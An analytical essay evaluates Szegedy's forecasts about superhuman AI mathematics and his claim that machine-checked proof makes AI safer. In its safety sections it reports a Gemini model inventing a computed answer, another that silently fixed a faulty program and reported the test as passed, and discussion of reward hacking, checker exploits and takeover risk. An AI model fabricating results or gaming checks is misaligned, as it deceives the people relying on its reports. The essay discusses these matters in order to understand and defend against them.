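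By early December of that year, Claude and Alpöge had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, AIAIAI.FYI reported. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Lean doesn't accept plausible-sounding text in place of a missing step, so Buzzard's worry doesn't apply to this proof.

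All three problems had been open for about 80 years or longer, and many able people had tried to solve them. If Szegedy meant that AI would be better than people at finding proofs, these results largely support his prediction, and they came about three years before the date he first gave.

Jacob Hilton defines a higher bar in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. He reserves the term "vastly superhuman" for a system that can, within a couple of hours, give a formal proof or disproof of anything a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. The results of 2026 can't show that any system meets this test, because a list of successes doesn't reveal how often the same system fails. None of the reported versions of Szegedy's forecast required this much.

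### Working without human direction

The Memo's *First ASI indicators achieved* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, says OpenAI's model produced the unit-distance proof autonomously and that leading mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, then checked it. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly describes Fable as "working alone" on the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian claim is harder to confirm because, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* noted just after the announcement, Alpöge had not made public how he prompted the model. He did say that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem to him.

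Smaller cases support the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers says GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. He found this "not particularly pleasant". Axios reported, citing Axiom's own founding mathematician, Ken Ono, that the company's system had sometimes taken an open research problem and returned a complete, machine-checked proof about 24 hours later.

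AI can therefore sometimes get from a question to a proof with little or no human guidance, but a person usually supplies the question. The forecast holds up fairly well if "without human direction" means without help during the proof, but much less well if the AI must also decide what to work on.

The 2026 date looks bold next to a bet made in March 2025 by Daniel Litt, a mathematician with a reputation as a sceptic about AI. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few published in 2025, working autonomously and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt would judge the quality. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, risking three times what he stood to win, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance.

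In February 2026, before any of the famous problems above had been solved, Litt said he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). His test is stricter than finding proofs, since a great paper also needs a good question and a clear account of why the answer matters. Still, less than a year before 2026 began, Litt, an informed sceptic, had thought something close to Szegedy's forecast unlikely even by 2030.

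### The whole job of a research mathematician

On this reading, Szegedy's forecast hasn't come true. Mathematicians also choose problems, invent concepts, explain results and decide what to pursue next. "People have tried to get machines to ask questions, and they're abysmal," Buzzard told Roytburg. He said the questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false, and pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is named after the person who posed it. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the models lack "broader agendas".

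Explanation is a problem too. Mathew said that one can check the Jacobian counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". According to The Decoder, Gowers worries that fewer people will spend years building deep expertise, and that within a decade or two the mathematical literature could grow enormously with no human community left that truly understands it.

His fear is about the future of mathematical culture, so it wouldn't refute a forecast about finding proofs. But Mathew's complaint is a reason not to call present systems superhuman mathematicians without qualification. If a proof is correct but nobody has learned much from it, part of the job is unfinished, though AI might do that part too.

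The weaknesses that Buzzard and Bubeck describe are mostly in judgement. A model can prove hard theorems and still be bad at identifying which results matter. Szegedy may not expect people to stop doing mathematics. The chapter titles of his May 2026 interview with The Information Bottleneck include the role of mathematicians in five to ten years and a comparison of AI to a telescope through which people see the mathematical universe.

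### Did AI take the route he expected?

In the same interview, Szegedy discussed what AI still lacked, which the hosts' chapter list gives as better verification and a much larger library of formal mathematics. Another chapter is about making Mathlib 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Mathlib has roughly 2.6 million lines, about a fifth of the length of the Fermat proof, so Szegedy's target would be 260 million to 2.6 billion lines.

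The episode came out on 4 May 2026. OpenAI announced the unit-distance result 16 days later, when no library of that size existed. Neither that result nor the Jacobian counterexample depended on one. OpenAI's model had produced a proof that mathematicians could read and check. Fable, a general-purpose model, found the Jacobian counterexample before it was checked in Lean. The Lean check helped settle doubts quickly, but anyone could have confirmed the counterexample with ordinary algebra.

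Axiom's system is closer to what Szegedy had in mind. According to Axios, the system translates a problem into Lean, develops the proof there and has a separate program check every step. Mathematicians write the explanation afterwards. The system has solved open problems this way, so the formal route works, but other routes have worked too, and the two famous disproofs did not come from the formal one.

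The role of verification is harder to judge than that of the library, because verification could have helped during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and it works badly if the grader accepts wrong ones. Szegedy's interview has a chapter on why Lean's certainty matters for this kind of training. If OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models partly on machine-checked proofs, his approach may have contributed even to results that the models first wrote in ordinary language, but the results alone don't show how much.

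He was wrong that a vastly larger library had to come first, but he may have been right about verification. He was more accurate about the date than about the conditions, which suggests that he underestimated how far general-purpose models could get with the mathematics already available.

In the May interview, he also predicted that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's leading language models, would no longer be the dominant design in five years. It is too early to judge this forecast, which runs to 2031.

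## What does he think about AI risk, and would machine-checked proof reduce it?

Szegedy seems to worry more about people than about machines. He believes formal proof can make powerful AI safer to use. His argument is strong for mathematics and for software that people can specify exactly, but much weaker for an AI that acts freely in the world, because nobody knows how to write down everything such a system should and shouldn't do.

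### What he has said about risk

At the xAI launch in July 2023, Elon Musk offered a theory of AI safety, saying that a "maximally curious" AI would find humanity more interesting than lifeless planets. Szegedy talked about mathematics instead, and said that high-level logical reasoning would show that an AI understands things rather than just imitating people.

In *AI for automating mathematics*, an undated talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, Szegedy called autoformalization a promising way to advance both mathematical knowledge and "the safety of AI systems". By September 2025, safety had become a large part of his case for it. TWIML AI's show summary presented formal reasoning as his "robust path toward AI safety", and in December the summary of The Flip Side's *Chris Szegedy on Co-Founding xAI with Elon Musk* (2025) described his focus as "verified superintelligence".

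In May 2026, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, the hosts of *The Information Bottleneck*, summed up Szegedy's view after interviewing him: "He distrusts humanity more than he distrusts AI." They had spent about two minutes at the end of the interview on whether one can formally verify alignment, meaning that an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want. They also discussed whether humanity will handle AI well.

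If that is a fair summary, his remedy doesn't address his main worry. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but a person chooses the specification, and a criminal can verify a program for stealing passwords. Proof would still give some protection against such people, because verified software should have fewer security flaws for them to exploit.

### Why the author of a proof needn't be trusted

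The safety argument begins with the weakness of informal reasoning, in which an error can go unnoticed anywhere in a long, plausible text. Errors also add up quickly. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) calculates that a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.004%, of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent. People can also mislead a model on purpose. Adversarial examples were an early case of a network failing where its makers hadn't checked, and a second network used to judge the first could fail in the same way.

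A proof checker is a short program that applies fixed logical rules. Finding a proof may take extraordinary intelligence, but checking one doesn't. The physicist Max Tegmark, who makes a similar case, compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) puts the length of a checker at 300 lines of Python.

So people can use a result from an AI they don't trust without reading the proof, as long as they run the checker themselves. Kontorovich tells of an experimental version of Google's Gemini that was supposed to compute the genus of a curve, a whole number that describes its shape. Gemini wrote correct code for a mathematics program but reported that the answer was one, when it was two. Someone had accidentally switched off its access to outside tools, so it had never run the code and had made up the result.

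### A sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and gives an AI this specification:

*For every input list, the output is in ascending order.*

Here is a program that meets it, with the proof:

```
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program is useless because it ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The proof is still valid, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

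The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, with the same number of copies of each. Without the requirement about copies, the program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output. The specification still doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would pass, though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders.

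Real models do make this kind of substitution. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong essay by engineers who write formal proofs, describes a test of an early version of Gemini. The engineers gave the model a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test that would examine it. Gemini corrected the program without saying so, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed.

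### Who checks the specification?

Anyone can read a two-line specification for sorting, but a research theorem depends on layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told a Stanford symposium in May 2026 that people are responsible for checking that the formal statements and definitions capture a paper's intended meaning. "This is still going to be a human activity," he said, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026).

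Szegedy disagrees. When Kontorovich raised the problem with him, he replied that it doesn't matter if the formal statements and definitions are wrong, and asked, "Don't you *believe* in mathematics?" He meant that mathematicians have always got definitions slightly wrong and fixed them when later work ran into trouble, and that wrong statements do no harm if nobody builds on them. In January 2026, in the Lean forum thread *Discussion* (Huschenbeth, 2026), Kontorovich described Szegedy's proposed check as "the long-term stability and success of the theory". Franz Huschenbeth, who started the thread, accepted that mathematics as a whole corrects itself, but still thought checking formal statements would be the mathematician's main contribution.

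Kontorovich gives an example of how the correction could work. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that users don't have to keep proving that denominators aren't zero. Suppose someone formalizes the fact that for every ε > 0 there is a whole number N with 1/N < ε, but forgets to say that N must be positive. Taking N = 0 "proves" it. The mistake surfaces when they use the result to show that 1/n approaches zero, because they need 1/n ≤ 1/N whenever n ≥ N, and this fails for N = 0.

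Kontorovich still doesn't accept Szegedy's view, and feels personally responsible for every formal statement he uses. On safety, Kontorovich has the stronger argument. Mathematicians can take years to notice a bad definition in a library, but an accident may be the first sign of a bad specification for a power station.

The best reply on Szegedy's behalf is to do the later work early. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (2026) proposes proving a few basic properties of each new definition before anyone builds on it, then asking a language model whether the definition fits them. These results can make the model's judgement more accurate. With the sorting program, an attempt to prove that the output is as long as the input would fail under the first specification and expose the gap. Such tests have plenty of problems to catch. The paper cites a case study in which only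 1 of 62 definitions was both correct and reusable, though some of the other 61 may have been correct but not reusable.

### Goals with no formal statement

"Do no harm" is a harder case because there is no agreed statement to check against. A formal version would need a definition of harm that settles, for example, whether helping an adult take a freely chosen risk is harmful. People disagree about that, and a proof checker can't resolve the disagreement. Most of ethics does not yet meet Szegedy's 2020 condition that a subject must first be "formalized precisely".

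Engineers can't specify what "harmless" means, but they can specify and prove narrower properties, such as that a medical pump never exceeds a certain dose or that a program never sends private files over the network. Enough guarantees of this kind could limit the damage from an AI whose goals nobody has verified. But they would cover only the dangers someone thought to list, and an AI that talks to people could still persuade one of them to do something foolish.

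David Dalrymple, a leading advocate of safety through formal verification, has moved in this direction. He was associated with the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he no longer thinks the world will coordinate on using AI safely, and now cares most about whether AI systems can recognise shared notions of good. He still considers verified software, the tool Szegedy favours, essential, but no longer thinks it is enough.

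### Claims about the physical world

A proof about a reactor controller is a proof about equations that describe the reactor. If the real reactor heats up faster than the equations predict, it can overheat even though the theorem is true. Proofs about computer chips have the same problem. In an attack called RowHammer, repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in the rows next to it, an effect that the usual mathematical model of a chip leaves out.

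Engineers can respond by proving that the controller is safe for every temperature within a wide range, instead of assuming one predicted temperature. The LessWrong essay points out that this often isn't enough, because many useful guarantees depend on specific facts about the hardware or the physics. Those facts have to go into the specification, which makes it longer and harder to review. Still, a formal proof lists its assumptions, and engineers can test them. The essay also recommends testing the real software against its formal model, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about one program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

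The hosts of The Information Bottleneck say Szegedy sees a path to "real guarantees" in protein folding, chemistry and parts of biology. Such guarantees are plausible for calculations within an accepted physical model, but whether a drug is safe for a patient depends on facts that only experiments can supply.

### Errors in the checker

If a bug lets someone prove a contradiction in a proof checker, they can use it to prove any statement. When the LessWrong essay appeared, the public bug list for Agda, another proof checker, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of proofs of a false statement. Even without such a bug, an AI could slip in an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof.

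In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) called the soundness of Lean's kernel "essential for AI safety" and warned that "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut". His answer is to keep the kernel small and check proofs with several independently written kernels, so that a false proof would have to be accepted by all of them. A tool called Comparator also checks that a submitted proof answers the original challenge.

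Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, lists the usual tests for a proof like Gauss's: whether Lean accepts it, whether it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and whether a separate checker agrees. He adds that these tests don't show whether the statement is right or whether the AI exploited a bug. By December 2025, he had found such exploitation to be rare, though he thought it could become more common and wasn't sure that Comparator was ready (Rute, 2025). Of all the objections, the one about bugs looks the most fixable, because a checker is a small program with a fixed job, and many people can inspect it.

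### Does it speed up capabilities?

Machine-checked proof probably also makes AI more capable, and Szegedy presents this as an advantage. TWIML AI's summary says formal methods supply the data needed to train models "capable of surpassing human scientists" in particular fields. His 2020 paper describes how this would work, through a loop of translation and proving that Rute (2024) calls "virtuous". *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has already formalized about a million competition problems to train on, and that another system, Goedel-Prover, has formalized 1.64 million statements.

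Szegedy's defenders can argue that AI companies would build stronger models anyway, and that the two famous disproofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models without the huge formal library he wanted. They can conclude that it is better if some of the new ability comes in a form that people can check. But this defence is strongest if formal data adds little to general capability. If the data is as powerful for training as Szegedy believes, it also speeds up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to specify.

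### Tegmark's plan and Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

A proof checker is a much better grader than a person who can be flattered or a neural network that can be fooled. A model can't get credit for an invalid proof unless it finds a bug in the checker. But the empty-list program would still pass, so the specification has to be right too. And most of what people want from AI, such as good advice, has no checker. Valid proofs aren't evidence about a model's motives, so a model could learn to write honest proofs in Lean and cheat everywhere else.

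Tegmark's plan deals with this more directly than Szegedy's. Szegedy wants very capable AI with a machine-checkable layer under its reasoning. Tegmark would use the most powerful networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with proofs, then deploy only the programs. If a brilliant researcher invented a better way to fly a rocket, he says, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher in the cockpit.

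In 2025 tests by Tegmark's group, people wrote the specifications and AI wrote the programs and proofs. The AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The Fermat formalization suggests that AI has become far better at Lean since then. The harder problem for Tegmark is that AI companies sell direct access to their strongest models, and customers want them for open-ended work that nobody could specify in advance.
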